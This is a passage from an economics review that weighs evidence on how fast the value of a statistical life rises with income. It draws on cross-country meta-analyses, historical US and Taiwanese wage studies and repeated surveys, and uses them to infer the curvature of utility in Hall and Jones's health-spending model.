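The difference between those two values is more reliable than the values themselves. In the draft, income per person rises 3.6-fold in 40 years, from $11,704 to $42,482 in 2005 dollars, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues put the rise at only 2.2-fold in 45 years. If spending on everything other than health had only doubled, the estimates would be 1.8 with improving technology and 2.5 without it. The fit also implies a v of about 17 in 2005, nearly three times Jones's value.

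### The slowdown since 2010

The recent pause in the growth of health spending's share of American GDP raises the same problem in reverse. Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, compare actual spending with the official 2010 forecast, which, extended to 2024, put health spending at 21.2 percent of GDP. The actual figure was 18.0 percent, nearly $1 trillion less that year. They point out that Hall and Jones's theory, Baumol's theory and the theory that technology drives spending all predict a rising share, so the slowdown is surprising under all three.

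They attribute 21 percent of the shortfall to technology that saves money, such as drugs that prevent heart attacks and surgery with fewer complications. Slower price growth accounts for 24 percent. Lower demand, which may reflect tighter insurance rules and higher charges to patients, accounts for 10 to 26 percent. Another 7 percent comes from better health that they cannot fully explain, and 6 percent from prices that fall over time, for example when drug patents expire. Together these causes account for 68 to 84 percent of the shortfall.

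The forecast is almost exactly what γ = 2 predicts. With a constant production elasticity, γ = 2 implies that the share would have risen from 17.2 percent in 2010 to 21.1 percent by 2024. Cutler and Klarnet's explanation of the shortfall may therefore also explain why γ = 2 fits so badly after 2010. If insurers kept spending below what patients wanted, or if cheap preventive drugs reduced the benefit of further spending, the value of life could have kept rising quickly while the share stayed flat.

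This reconciles γ = 2 with the recent data but isn't evidence for that value. The official forecasters extended past trends regardless of their cause. Someone who thinks technology and insurance caused the earlier rise would expect the health share to flatten once those forces weakened, even with log utility.

The timing of the slowdown is also a problem for the idea that rising income generates new medical technology. Smith and colleagues (2022) find that the part of spending growth they attribute to technology and other unmeasured causes fell in 17 of 20 countries after 2004, several years before the Great Recession. Smith and Newhouse put the average reduction at 1.1 percentage points of spending growth a year. If rising incomes were the main cause of expensive new treatments, a widespread fall before the recession would need another explanation. Governments and insurers may have become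 less willing to pay for treatments with small benefits, which would have encouraged companies to look for cheaper ones.

### What the health share can identify

All these explanations change the same equation. In the model, the ratio of health spending to other spending equals η·v. Insurance, ageing and prices can move actual spending away from that level, so the equation needs a further factor, q, for their combined effect:

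s/(1−s) = q·η·v.

Data on the share give only the left-hand side. The growth of v depends on γ, so any γ fits the data as long as q·η changed by the right amount. In terms of growth rates,

γ = 1 − 1/v + (growth of s/(1−s) − growth of q − growth of η)/(growth of other spending),

where each growth rate is a change in logarithms and 1/v is an average over the period. A rival cause that raises q or η lowers the γ needed to fit the data. Falling returns to medicine, which lower η, raise it.

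The table shows, for each curvature, how much q·η must have changed to match the rise in the American health share from 6.9 percent in 1970 to 17.7 percent in 2019. Other spending per person about doubled over that period.

| Curvature γ | Growth in v, 1970–2019 | Required change in q·η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 14% | +156% |
| 1.5 | 67% | +74% |
| 2 | 148% | +17% |
| 2.5 | 273% | −22% |
| 3 | 472% | −49% |

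Estimates of the rival causes narrow the range only when combined with information about η. The contributions of ageing, insurance and prices in the 2022 study together imply that q rose by about half. In that case, η must have fallen by about a fifth if γ is 2, risen by about a sixth if γ is 1.5, and risen by about 70 percent if utility is logarithmic.

Economists disagree even about the direction of that change. In the full model by Hall and Jones, the average production elasticity falls as more people reach old age. In the simple model by Fonseca and colleagues, better technology raises η by two-thirds, close to what log utility requires. Mortality data are too noisy to settle the matter. The oil study holds national technology fixed, which avoids part of the problem, but its low elasticity could also reflect diminishing returns to hospital care within a region. The income elasticity of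 the VSL provides a more direct test, because η doesn't enter its formula.

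## Cross-country estimates of the income elasticity of VSL

At today's American average, log utility predicts an income elasticity of 1.17 for the VSL and γ = 2 predicts 2.17. Economists have mostly measured the elasticity by comparing VSL studies from countries with different incomes. Their estimates centre on 1 and tend to be higher among poorer countries than richer ones.

### Recovering an elasticity from many studies

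Suppose one study finds a VSL of $2 million in a country where the average income is $20,000, and another finds $4.3 million where it is $40,000. Income doubles and the VSL rises 2.15-fold. Dividing the logarithm of 2.15 by the logarithm of 2 gives an elasticity of 1.10. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, does the same thing by fitting a line:

log VSL = constant + ε × log income + other factors.

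The slope of the line is the elasticity. The other factors can include the method of each study, the type of risk and the year.

The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of its 2025 report on mortality risk, fits this line to 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, using data from 1970 to 2023. The average study contributes 14 estimates, often for the same workers or survey respondents. The OECD therefore uses a model that allows for differences within and between studies, and it gives more weight to more precise estimates. The last column of the table shows each elasticity minus 1/v, with v set to 6.

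| Model | Elasticity ε | Confidence interval | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 1.11 | 0.67 to 1.55 | 0.94 |
| With controls for method and age of data | 1.02 | 0.54 to 1.49 | 0.85 |
| With year effects | 1.14 | 0.53 to 1.75 | 0.97 |
| With country effects | 1.62 | −1.54 to 4.79 | 1.46 |

Year effects limit the comparison to different countries in the same year, so worldwide trends cannot influence the slope. Country effects limit the comparison to the same country at different dates. The data contain only one income level for 18 of the 49 countries, so those countries contribute nothing to the last row. That row uses about 40 percent of the estimates, most of them from a few countries with many studies, and its interval is too wide to exclude any plausible curvature.

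The other three intervals all contain the log-utility prediction of 1.17, and none contains the 2.17 predicted under γ = 2. Even the top of the first interval implies a γ of only 1.38. γ = 2 fits even worse across wide income gaps, because the elasticity it predicts rises as consumption falls.

The OECD uses GDP per person in place of income because VSL studies seldom report participants' incomes. If researchers in poor countries mostly survey city dwellers who earn more than the national average, the resulting VSLs will be high relative to GDP per person, and the estimated elasticity will be too low.

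### Results by method and income group

The OECD elasticities from stated-preference surveys are 1.33 to 1.45, excluding the models with country effects. Revealed-preference studies, which infer values from behaviour and include the hedonic wage studies, give 0.71 to 1.35. The corresponding ranges for γ are about 1.2 to 1.3 and 0.5 to 1.2, respectively. The age of the data matters less, with newer studies giving elasticities of 1.12 to 1.25 and older ones 0.98 to 1.14.

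The differences between income groups are larger. The OECD's separate estimates of the elasticity range from 1.16 to 2.14 for low- and middle-income countries and from −0.6 to 1.5 for high-income countries. Most of these estimates are statistically insignificant. Incomes differ relatively little among rich countries, so an unusually high or low VSL in one of them can strongly affect the estimated elasticity.

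The OECD reads these results as a sign that the elasticity may be higher in poorer countries, but it doesn't consider the estimates robust enough to recommend a separate value for each group.

### The estimates that came before

For years the standard figure was lower. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002), the statistical summary that Hall and Jones set aside in their drafts, reports an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6, which implies a γ of 0.3 to 0.4.

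Viscusi and Aldy also showed that four earlier meta-analyses disagreed mostly because they used different data, rather than different equations. The meta-analyses had reported elasticities from 0.46 to 1.66. When Viscusi and Aldy refitted the four models to a single set of wage studies, the range narrowed to between 0.51 and 0.61, as Hammitt and Robinson recount.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates from 68 studies, four-fifths of them American, and separated the American wage studies from the rest. Their main concern was publication bias. Imprecise estimates scatter widely around the true value, so if researchers and journals discard the low or negative ones, those that remain will be too high on average.

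In Viscusi and Masterman's data, the average VSL is $15.6 million outside the United States and $13.0 million inside it, although average income in the foreign samples is about 30 percent lower. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that poorer workers put a higher price on their lives. Viscusi and Masterman think researchers abroad treat American values as a guide to what is plausible and leave out results that fall far below them.

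To correct for the bias, they add each estimate's standard error to the regression. The American elasticity then falls from 0.72 to 0.52, while the elasticity for other countries barely changes, from 1.08 to 1.10. The implied γ is about 0.35 for Americans and 0.94 elsewhere.

Viscusi and Masterman give each study its own constant, so these slopes come from income differences within studies. This removes differences in method between studies, but it also means the figure of 1.10 does not come from comparing Pakistan with Switzerland. Of the 13 foreign countries, only India and Pakistan were not high-income.

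They then looked for a decline in the elasticity using quantile regression, which fits separate lines through the low, middle and high parts of the VSL distribution. The slope is 2.58 at the 5th percentile and 0.35 at the 95th, which they take as indirect evidence that the elasticity is higher among the poor. But quantile regression ranks an estimate by how high it is for its level of income, so the 5th percentile also includes unusually low estimates from rich countries. When they tested directly for a bend by adding the square of log income, the squared term was far from significant.

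Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated the income elasticity of VSL using 1,145 stated-preference estimates from 27 countries. The elasticity is 1.05 when income is the only explanatory variable. It falls to 0.71 once they control for respondents' age and the size and type of the risk, and to 0.69 with a correction for publication bias.

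Quantile regressions again show the elasticity declining. It is close to 1 for VSLs below about $2 million, and above that level it is 0.85 in the simple model and 0.55 in the model with controls. Masterman and Viscusi extrapolate down from the American VSL to translate the $2 million into an income per person, which is $8,809 in the simple model and $3,212 in the model with controls. They also fitted lines with a bend at $7,500, $8,500 or $9,500 of income, and in each case the slope was steeper below the bend. These fits are better evidence of a decline because they sort the estimates by income.

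They recommend the simple model for transferring a VSL from one country to another, because it captures cultural and other differences that accompany income. But the formula for γ requires the effect of consumption alone, which the model with controls comes closer to measuring. One of those controls corrects a known flaw in surveys. The VSL should hardly depend on the size of a small risk reduction, but in these data it falls by 0.4 percent when the reduction offered is one percent larger. With controls, the elasticity for richer countries implies a γ of 0.38, compared with 0.68 in the simple model.

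### The elasticities that agencies assume

The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, another chapter of the 2025 report, advises governments to use an elasticity of 1. It also suggests testing 0.5 within the high-income group and 1.5 within the low- and middle-income group. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 lowers Tanzania's VSL from about $240,000 to $127,000.

Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, make a similar choice in interim values for members of the World Health Organization (WHO). They start from an American VSL of $13.4 million and apply an elasticity of 1 to every country. As a check, they use 1.5 for low-income countries, 1.2 for middle-income countries and 1 for the rest. The 1.5 comes from a few direct studies and the 1.2 from expert judgement. The average person in a low-income country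 would pay 1.56 percent of income to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death with an elasticity of 1, and 0.27 percent with 1.5. Pega and colleagues say that others should not cite their approach as WHO's recommended method.

Tables of national VSLs built this way are no evidence about the elasticity, because comparing two countries in them only recovers the elasticity assumed in building them. The OECD's averages for groups of countries have some of the same problem, because the OECD used an elasticity of 1 to adjust them for the income difference between the countries studied and the whole group.

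That adjustment does preserve the ratio of VSL to GDP per person found in each group's studies, and both ratios follow from an OECD example. A country on the border between the groups, with GDP of $13,485 per person, would have a VSL of $1.7 million if it counted as high-income and $1.1 million if it did not. So the VSL is about 126 times GDP per person in the studies from rich countries and 82 times in the others. Across a fivefold gap in income, that difference implies an elasticity of about 1.3.

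A VSL of 82 times GDP also means that v is lower in poorer countries. If people there have 40 years left to live and consume two-thirds of GDP, v is about 3, so we subtract 0.3 from the elasticity instead of 0.17. The OECD's range of 1.16 to 2.14 for those countries then implies a γ between 0.8 and 1.8.

### Direct studies in poorer countries

Studies that measure the VSL in a poor country test the predicted level without extrapolation, but there are few of them. Pega and colleagues count 17 in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and only three of those countries are low-income.

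Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for VSL studies in the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 that met their criteria, from 15 countries, all of which are now middle- or high-income. For each study, they calculated the income elasticity implied by the difference between its estimate and an American VSL of 162 times income. These elasticities range from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5.

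The method partly guarantees this result. Robinson and colleagues first dropped 12 of their 27 estimates as implausible because the ratio of the VSL to national income per person was either below 20 or above the US ratio. In a country poorer than the United States, a ratio below the US one implies an elasticity above 1. The cutoff is reasonable if one already believes that poorer people spend a smaller share of income on safety, but then the remaining studies can't be used as evidence for that belief. Robinson and colleagues see no clear relationship between the VSL and income across the studies they kept.

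National income per person is also a poor proxy for the incomes of the people in these studies. In six of the ten studies that reported participants' incomes, the average was within 50 percent of national income per person. In the other four, it ranged from 29 to 290 percent of that figure.

The estimated elasticity also depends on how currencies are converted. In 2015, India's income per person was $6,060 when adjusted for local prices and $1,600 at market exchange rates. The United States was about 10 times richer by the first measure and 35 times by the second. Switching to exchange rates widens the gaps in VSL and income by the same factor, which pulls any elasticity towards 1. Between India and the United States, an elasticity of 1.5 at local prices becomes about 1.3 at exchange rates.

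Hammitt and Ibarrarán estimated VSLs from wages in Mexico City and compared them with American VSLs themselves, which avoids some of the selection problem. Hammitt and Robinson report that the comparison implies an income elasticity between 1.4 and 2.0 if income explains the whole difference.

The best-known study of behaviour in a low-income country is León and Miguel (2013), *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, which inferred the VSL from how travellers in Sierra Leone got to and from the international airport. Their options differed in cost and in the risk of death. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for others. Differences in earnings accounted for most of the gap, and the implied income elasticity was 1.77. A later version, *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2016), points out that people from different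 countries all faced the same choice. Differences in survey wording or labour markets therefore cannot explain the result.

The table shows the annual consumption at which each calibrated function would produce these travellers' VSLs. It assumes 40 remaining years of life and an American VSL of $9.6 million. The last column gives the average elasticity between the two groups.

| Curvature γ | Consumption for a VSL of $577,000 | Consumption for a VSL of $924,000 | Elasticity between them |
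|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | $2,400 | $3,900 | 1.0 |
| 1 (log) | $3,900 | $5,700 | 1.25 |
| 1.33 | $7,000 | $9,200 | 1.77 |
| 2 | $12,400 | $14,700 | 2.7 |
| 3 | $17,900 | $20,100 | 4.0 |

People who fly in and out of Sierra Leone are much better off than most of its residents and could plausibly consume any of these amounts, so the level of their VSLs does not identify γ. The income elasticity of their VSLs is more informative, and it matches a γ of about 1.3. None of the well-designed comparisons here supports a higher γ, but this estimate comes from one group of air travellers making one kind of choice.

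### A lower bound from future earnings

Hammitt and Robinson's lower bound on the VSL is another way to check high elasticities, and it doesn't require a VSL study in the poor country. Under this bound, the VSL should be at least the present value of future earnings, and also of future consumption. American data easily satisfy the earnings version. In 2000, future earnings and household work at age 40 were worth about $1.1 million, well below the VSL of about $5 million.

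For poorer countries, Hammitt and Robinson start with an American VSL of $6.3 million and reduce it using elasticities of 1, 1.5 and 2. They compare each result with the future income of someone halfway through life, calculated as national income per person over the remaining life expectancy, discounted at 3 percent a year. The last column of the table gives the elasticity at which the VSL would equal this future income.

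| Country | Income per person, 2007 | Value of future income | VSL if ε = 1.5 | VSL if ε = 2 | Highest ε that meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $9,560 | $203,000 | $600,000 | $274,000 | 2.2 |
| China | $5,370 | $127,000 | $253,000 | $86,000 | 1.8 |
| India | $2,740 | $64,000 | $92,000 | $23,000 | 1.6 |
| Kenya | $1,540 | $35,000 | $39,000 | $7,000 | 1.5 |
| Ethiopia | $780 | $19,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 | 1.4 |
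| Liberia | $290 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $300 | 1.35 |

With an elasticity of 2, a Liberian would pay three cents to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Their future income is worth about $7,000, so the expected loss of income alone is 68 cents. With an elasticity of 1, people in every country would pay at least their expected loss of income.

Hammitt and Robinson still consider elasticities above 1 sensible for poor countries. They recommend trying several elasticities and replacing any VSL that falls below the bound. Robinson et al. and Pega et al. later adopted a simpler bound, a minimum VSL of 20 times annual income.

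The estimates by income group suggest that the elasticity is lower among the rich, although a limit on the average elasticity across a wide income gap does not by itself rule out a higher one.

### How well γ + 1/v fits

Under the formula ε = γ + 1/v, the elasticity declines with income only when it is above 1. If it is below 1, v falls as people get richer, so 1/v grows and the elasticity rises.

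The next table compares the formula with the estimates. The predictions are for consumption of $8,000 and $40,000.

| Source | Elasticity among poorer people | Elasticity among richer people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, γ = 2 | 4.50 | 2.17 |
| Prediction, log utility | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Prediction, γ = 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| OECD, separate income groups | 1.16 to 2.14 | −0.6 to 1.5 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, simple model | about 1.0 | 0.85 |
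| Masterman and Viscusi, with controls | about 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Viscusi and Masterman, other countries and US | 1.10 | 0.52 |

With γ = 2, the elasticity falls steeply as income rises but is too high at both ends of the income range. Log utility gives an elasticity that is about right for poorer countries and for the OECD's full sample, but too high for rich countries if the estimates near 0.5 are correct. A γ of 0.38 reproduces the 0.55 for rich countries, but it implies an even lower elasticity for poorer countries, where the studies find one about twice as high.

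No single value of γ therefore reproduces the whole pattern. One way to fit it is to let curvature fall with income, from around 1 in poorer countries to perhaps 0.4 in rich ones. The first extra dollars would then relieve hardship, and later ones would lose their value more slowly than log utility implies. Setting γ = 2 implies instead that, as a rich country grows richer, extra dollars lose their value faster than under log utility.

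Alternatively, the decline may be partly an artefact. Viscusi and Masterman found no significant change in the elasticity with income in the wage data, and the OECD's estimates for rich countries are too imprecise to distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1.2. The evidence for an elasticity near 1 for the world as a whole is much stronger than the evidence for a difference between rich and poor countries. If the elasticity is the same everywhere, γ is about 0.8 to 1.

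Errors in the data could hide a γ of 2 only if studies in poorer countries overstated the VSL more than twelvefold. With that curvature, someone with one-fifth of American consumption would have a VSL of about $130,000, whereas the OECD's slope of 1.11 implies about $1.6 million. Publication bias tends to inflate the estimates, but an error of that size would be extraordinary.

Mismeasured income is a more serious threat. If participants in the poorer country earned twice the national average, the true income gap would be 2.5-fold instead of fivefold. The same VSLs would then imply an elasticity of 1.95, not far below the 2.3 that γ = 2 predicts over that smaller gap. The ten studies that report individual incomes don't consistently show this pattern, since some participants earned far less than the national average. Viscusi and Masterman avoid most of this problem by using each sample's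 average income instead of GDP, and their elasticity outside the United States is still only 1.10.

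## Estimates within countries and over time

Comparisons between countries put the income elasticity of the VSL at about 1, which implies a curvature γ of 0.8 to 1. But Hall and Jones's model describes one society growing richer, and countries with different incomes also differ in their laws, jobs and attitudes to danger. Measuring the VSL repeatedly in one place tests the model more directly. The few researchers who have done this report elasticities from below 1 to almost 5. The OECD's own estimate from changes within countries is too imprecise to help.

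### American wages from 1940 to 1980

*Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn 2003) gives the first nationwide estimates of the American VSL at more than one date. For each census from 1940 to 1980, Costa and Kahn compared men's hourly pay across industries with different rates of fatal accidents, controlling for age, education, race, marital status and state. In one version, for young men with a high-school education, the VSL in 1990 dollars was $1.0 million in 1940, $1.3 million in 1950, $1.7 million in 1960, $2.9 million in 1970 and $4.3 million in 1980.

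The elasticity of these values with respect to national income per person is 1.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.1. A second version of the wage equation gives 1.7, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.1. At a value-of-life ratio v of 6, the two estimates imply a γ of 1.3 and 1.5, respectively. This is the American study that Hall and Jones cite as evidence that the VSL grows about twice as fast as income, but Costa and Kahn find an elasticity of 2 only when they hold the average risk of men's jobs constant.

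Each elasticity comes from just five observations, one per census, and those observations are uncertain. In 1960, for example, the extra pay for dangerous work was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out 1980, when the official survey of accidents had changed, lowers the two elasticities slightly, to 1.3 and 1.6.

Costa and Kahn think they understated the growth of the VSL for two reasons. Their data omit benefits other than wages, which became a larger part of pay. Insurance for injured workers also became more generous, so workers needed less extra pay to accept a risk. However, they could not adjust consistently for non-fatal injuries, which could have led them to overstate the growth. Adjusting the 1980 estimate alone cuts the extra pay for fatal risk by about a quarter, but the trend is too high only if the adjustment would have been smaller in earlier decades.

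Older studies of dangerous industries provide a rough check. Costa and Kahn extend their trend backwards to predict a VSL of $0.3 million in 1900 and $0.6 million in 1920. Other researchers found $0.1 million for American railway workers around 1900 and $0.2 million to $0.8 million for coal miners in the 1910s and 1920s. An elasticity of 1 would put the average for 1900 to 1920 at $1.0 million to $1.3 million, above all of these. The comparison favours an elasticity above 1, but it doesn't show how far above, because miners and railwaymen probably minded danger less than most people.

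### Taiwan's fivefold rise

The other study Hall and Jones cite is an unpublished 2000 draft by James Hammitt, Jin-Tan Liu and Jin-Long Liu, "Survival is a Luxury Good". When the three economists published their work in 2022, they rephrased the title as a question and concluded that the elasticity was no larger than 1.

In Taiwan in 1982, one additional death a year per 10,000 workers was associated with 1.6 percent higher pay. By 1997 the premium was 4.3 percent, and real hourly pay had more than doubled. Together, these increases raised the estimated VSL from $0.9 million to $4.8 million in 1991 dollars, while the rate of fatal accidents fell by half.

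The elasticity that Hammitt and colleagues found is much higher for household earnings than for GDP because household earnings grew by only about 60 percent, while GDP per person grew 2.7-fold. Household earnings grew less partly because fewer members of each household worked. Using only the first and last of the 16 years lowers the two elasticities from at least 4.0 and 2.4 to 3.4 and 1.7, respectively, because the VSL peaked at $7.1 million in 1995 and then fell by a third. The elasticity with respect to the hourly wage between the same two years is 2.1.

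The later estimates also look suspiciously high. At the 1995 peak, the VSL was about 600 times GDP per person, nearly four times the American ratio. The pay gap between dangerous and safe industries in the 1990s therefore probably reflected more than workers' dislike of danger. Hammitt and colleagues suggest that new industries such as microelectronics were safer but also offered better careers, so steelmakers and other older firms may have had to raise wages to keep their staff. A wage equation would count that increase as payment for risk.

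### A correction for workers' choice of job

In a hedonic wage study, researchers assume that more dangerous jobs pay more and that each worker picks the job he or she likes best from those on offer. The rate at which wages rise with risk at that job measures the worker's VSL. Workers who care less about safety choose riskier jobs. The measured VSL therefore depends on income, on which jobs employers offer and on which workers take them. When the average VSL rises, researchers who simply compare it with income attribute all of the rise to income.

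Hammitt and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their first results. In theory, a person who faces more risk should, if anything, pay slightly more to reduce it. But in the Taiwanese averages, higher risk went with a lower VSL after adjusting for income, as expected if less cautious workers took the dangerous jobs.

Their correction has two stages:

1. They predict the risk of the job each worker will choose from characteristics such as age, sex, education and household income. That year's wage equation then gives a predicted VSL for each worker.
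2. They pool about 185,000 workers from all 16 years and estimate how the predicted VSL varies with household income, holding predicted job risk, age, education and household size constant.

The second stage gives an elasticity of 0.75 to 0.91 when it allows for workers choosing their risk and VSL together, and 0.65 to 0.73 when it does not. The whole range implies a γ of 0.5 to 0.7.

This is the right quantity in one respect, because γ is a parameter of an individual's utility function. If that function is stable, a person's VSL should respond to national growth in the same way as to being richer than a neighbour. But two features of the method make the result much less informative about growth.

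The first concerns the wage equation, in which a given risk adds the same percentage to everyone's pay in a given year. Each worker's predicted VSL is that percentage multiplied by predicted pay, so within any one year the VSL is proportional to predicted pay by construction, whatever workers think about safety. The second stage also uses changes over time, but earnings differ far more between households in the same year than average earnings changed over the 16 years. An elasticity somewhat below 1 is therefore close to what the method would produce even if valuations of safety differed much more or much less between rich and poor workers.

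The second feature is the assumption that technology changed the combinations of pay and risk that jobs offered while workers' preferences stayed the same. If growth made everyone in Taiwan value safety more, employers everywhere would have to pay more for dangerous work, and pay would rise more steeply with risk. The method treats that change as part of the market each worker faces, but it may be the effect that a model of a growing society needs to capture. With an elasticity of 0.65 to 0.91, the growth of household earnings explains a rise in the VSL of only 36 to 53 percent, which leaves most of the fivefold increase unexplained.

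With the correction, Taiwan no longer supports a γ of 2, because the raw comparison reflects more than income. But the correction does not show that the VSL grows more slowly than income when a whole society gets richer.

### Repeated surveys

Surveys avoid the problem of job choice because researchers decide which risks people are asked to value. Hammitt, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing mortality risk in China*, surveyed residents of the city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016. They asked whether people would buy a hypothetical treatment, at various prices, that would lower the chance of dying in the next year by 3 or 5 in 10,000.

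The VSL rose from about $21,500 to $550,000. After adjustment for inflation, it rose 19-fold while median income rose 2.7-fold, which implies an elasticity of 3.0. These figures leave out people who would refuse the treatment even if it were free. Including them lowers the VSL in both years and raises the elasticity to 3.4.

Within each survey, however, the estimated effect of income is close to zero, and richer respondents offered no more than poorer ones. If income alone raised the VSL so much between the surveys, its effect should also be visible within each one.

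The first price respondents heard also differed greatly between the surveys, ranging from 5 to 100 yuan in 2005 and from 300 to 5,000 yuan in 2016. Respondents who are unsure what a small reduction in risk is worth may take that price as a hint. The researchers needed higher prices to match higher incomes, but the lowest opening price in 2016 was three times the highest in 2005, so some of the increase in the VSL may come from the questionnaire.

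Alberini and Ščasný (2021), in *On the validity of the estimates of the VSL from contingent valuation*, used the same questionnaire in the Czech Republic in 2014 and 2019, raising the prices only to match inflation. They asked people aged 45 to 60 about reductions in the risk of dying from cancer. The VSL in the second survey was 1.41 times as high as in the first, and the implied income elasticity is 0.77.

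That figure depends on the 2014 sample, which happened to be much poorer than the population of the same age. According to a draft in the European Chemicals Agency's *Determinants of willingness-to-pay for cancer risk avoidance* (2019), average household income was 57 percent higher in the second sample, but incomes in the country had grown by only 19 percent. Dividing the growth in the VSL by national income growth instead would give an elasticity of about 2, but it would match the respondents' valuations with incomes that were not their own.

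Holding respondents' income constant removes most of the difference between 2014 and 2019, and the remainder is not statistically significant. The Czech result therefore comes largely from comparing richer and poorer respondents. Within the separate surveys, the elasticity was 0.74 in 2014 and 0.52 in 2019. Five years of moderate growth is too short a period to show how the VSL responds to growth itself.

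### Comparing people at one time

Most surveys are done once, and they usually find that the VSL rises much more slowly than income. Hammitt and colleagues' Taiwanese study lists several with elasticities between 0.1 and 0.4. Hoffmann, Krupnick and Qin (2017), in *Building a set of internationally comparable value of statistical life studies*, found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.25 among residents of three Chinese cities.

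American wage data give a higher figure. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2011), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, followed workers through five rounds of a national survey and matched them to detailed records of deaths at work. They gave each worker a separate constant to remove lasting differences in skill and other traits. They also used quantile regression to estimate how the extra pay for risk differs between low and high wages, a pattern that the Taiwanese wage equation assumes.

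Their overall elasticity is about 1.4, which implies a γ of 1.2. The elasticity falls from about 2.2 in the lowest income decile to 1.2 in the highest. The formula ε = γ + 1/v predicts some decline, but not one this steep. With log utility, an elasticity of 2.2 requires a v of 0.83 and an elasticity of 1.2 requires a v of 5, and v would rise that much only if consumption rose 65-fold. The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths of workers is far smaller. Either curvature falls with income, as some of the international estimates also suggest, or the figure for the lowest-paid workers is too high.

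### The implied curvature

The table subtracts 1/v from each elasticity, with v set to 6.

| Study | Comparison | Elasticity ε | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn | US wages, 1940–1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Costa and Kahn | The same, holding job risk constant | 2.0 to 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Hammitt and colleagues | Taiwanese wages, 1982–1997, against household earnings | 4.0 to 4.8 | 3.8 to 4.6 |
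| Hammitt and colleagues | The same, against GDP per person | 2.4 to 3.0 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Hammitt and colleagues | Against GDP per person, holding job risk constant | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Hammitt and colleagues | Taiwanese workers, two-stage method | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Hammitt and colleagues | Chengdu surveys, 2005 and 2016 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Alberini and Ščasný | Czech surveys, 2014 and 2019 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
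| Alberini and Ščasný | Respondents within each Czech survey | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Kniesner and colleagues | US workers at different wages | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Respondents in three Chinese cities | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Several other surveys | Respondents within each survey | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.2 |

A v of 6 is a reasonable approximation for American workers but not for people in Chengdu. Surveys there put the VSL at 15 times annual income in 2005 and 106 times in 2016. If people had 40 years left to live and consumed what they earned, v was only about 0.4 in 2005 and 2.7 in 2016. At such low values, 1/v accounts for much of the elasticity, and the utility function that fits both surveys has a γ of 2.0 instead of 2.8.

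This apparent support for Hall and Jones's preferred value is fragile. The same calculation gives a γ of 1.2 when it includes everyone, even those who would refuse a free treatment. Both versions also rely on a v below 1 in 2005, which violates Hammitt and Robinson's lower bound.

The lowest estimates cannot be accepted as they stand either. A γ of zero means that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and a negative γ means that it is worth more to the rich person. Hardly anyone believes either, so the surveys must be capturing only part of the effect of income.

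### Why the designs disagree

One possible explanation is the way surveys measure income. A person's VSL should depend on how much they expect to consume over many years, but surveys usually ask about current income. In Chengdu in 2016, 18 percent of respondents reported no income, though they must have been consuming something, and another 30 percent did not answer. If half of the variation in reported income comes from mistakes and temporary changes, the measured elasticity will be half the true one. An estimate of 0.4 would then imply a true elasticity of 0.8, and the implied γ would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Growth in national income is mostly lasting, so comparisons over time largely avoid this problem.

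Comparisons over time have a different problem, because attitudes to safety can change for reasons other than income. As the OECD points out, an elasticity calculated from two dates assumes that preferences stayed the same. Even a slow change matters. In Costa and Kahn's data, income per person grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year. If rising concern about safety had added 1 percent a year to the VSL on its own, the elasticity due to income would be 0.4 lower, or 1.1 to 1.3, which is about what log utility predicts. In Chengdu, if the elasticity were 1, the remaining sevenfold increase in the VSL would have to come from attitudes, the questionnaire and other factors.

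Changes in attitudes can also lower the estimate. In the Czech surveys, the share of respondents who reported the greatest dread of cancer fell from 44 to 35 percent. People who dread cancer more have a higher VSL, so this decline reduced VSL growth.

Falling job risk also complicates the wage studies, because workers may value further safety improvements less as jobs become safer, which would hide part of the effect of income. Holding risk constant raises Costa and Kahn's elasticity to about 2.0. In Taiwan, the same adjustment lowers the elasticity with respect to GDP to between 1.3 and 1.7. Income rose while risk fell in both places, and neither set of averages has enough independent variation to separate the effects of income and risk reliably. The adjusted Taiwanese estimates are compatible with both log utility and a γ of 2.

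The income elasticity estimated from survey averages can also differ from the elasticity across individuals. Chengdu is the extreme case, with an elasticity of 3.0 between surveys and almost zero within them. The ideal data would follow the same people for years and repeatedly measure what they would pay for safety, but the OECD notes that no such data exist. Its 2025 review covers the American, Taiwanese, Chinese and Czech studies and finds it difficult to say how the VSL responds to growth within a country.

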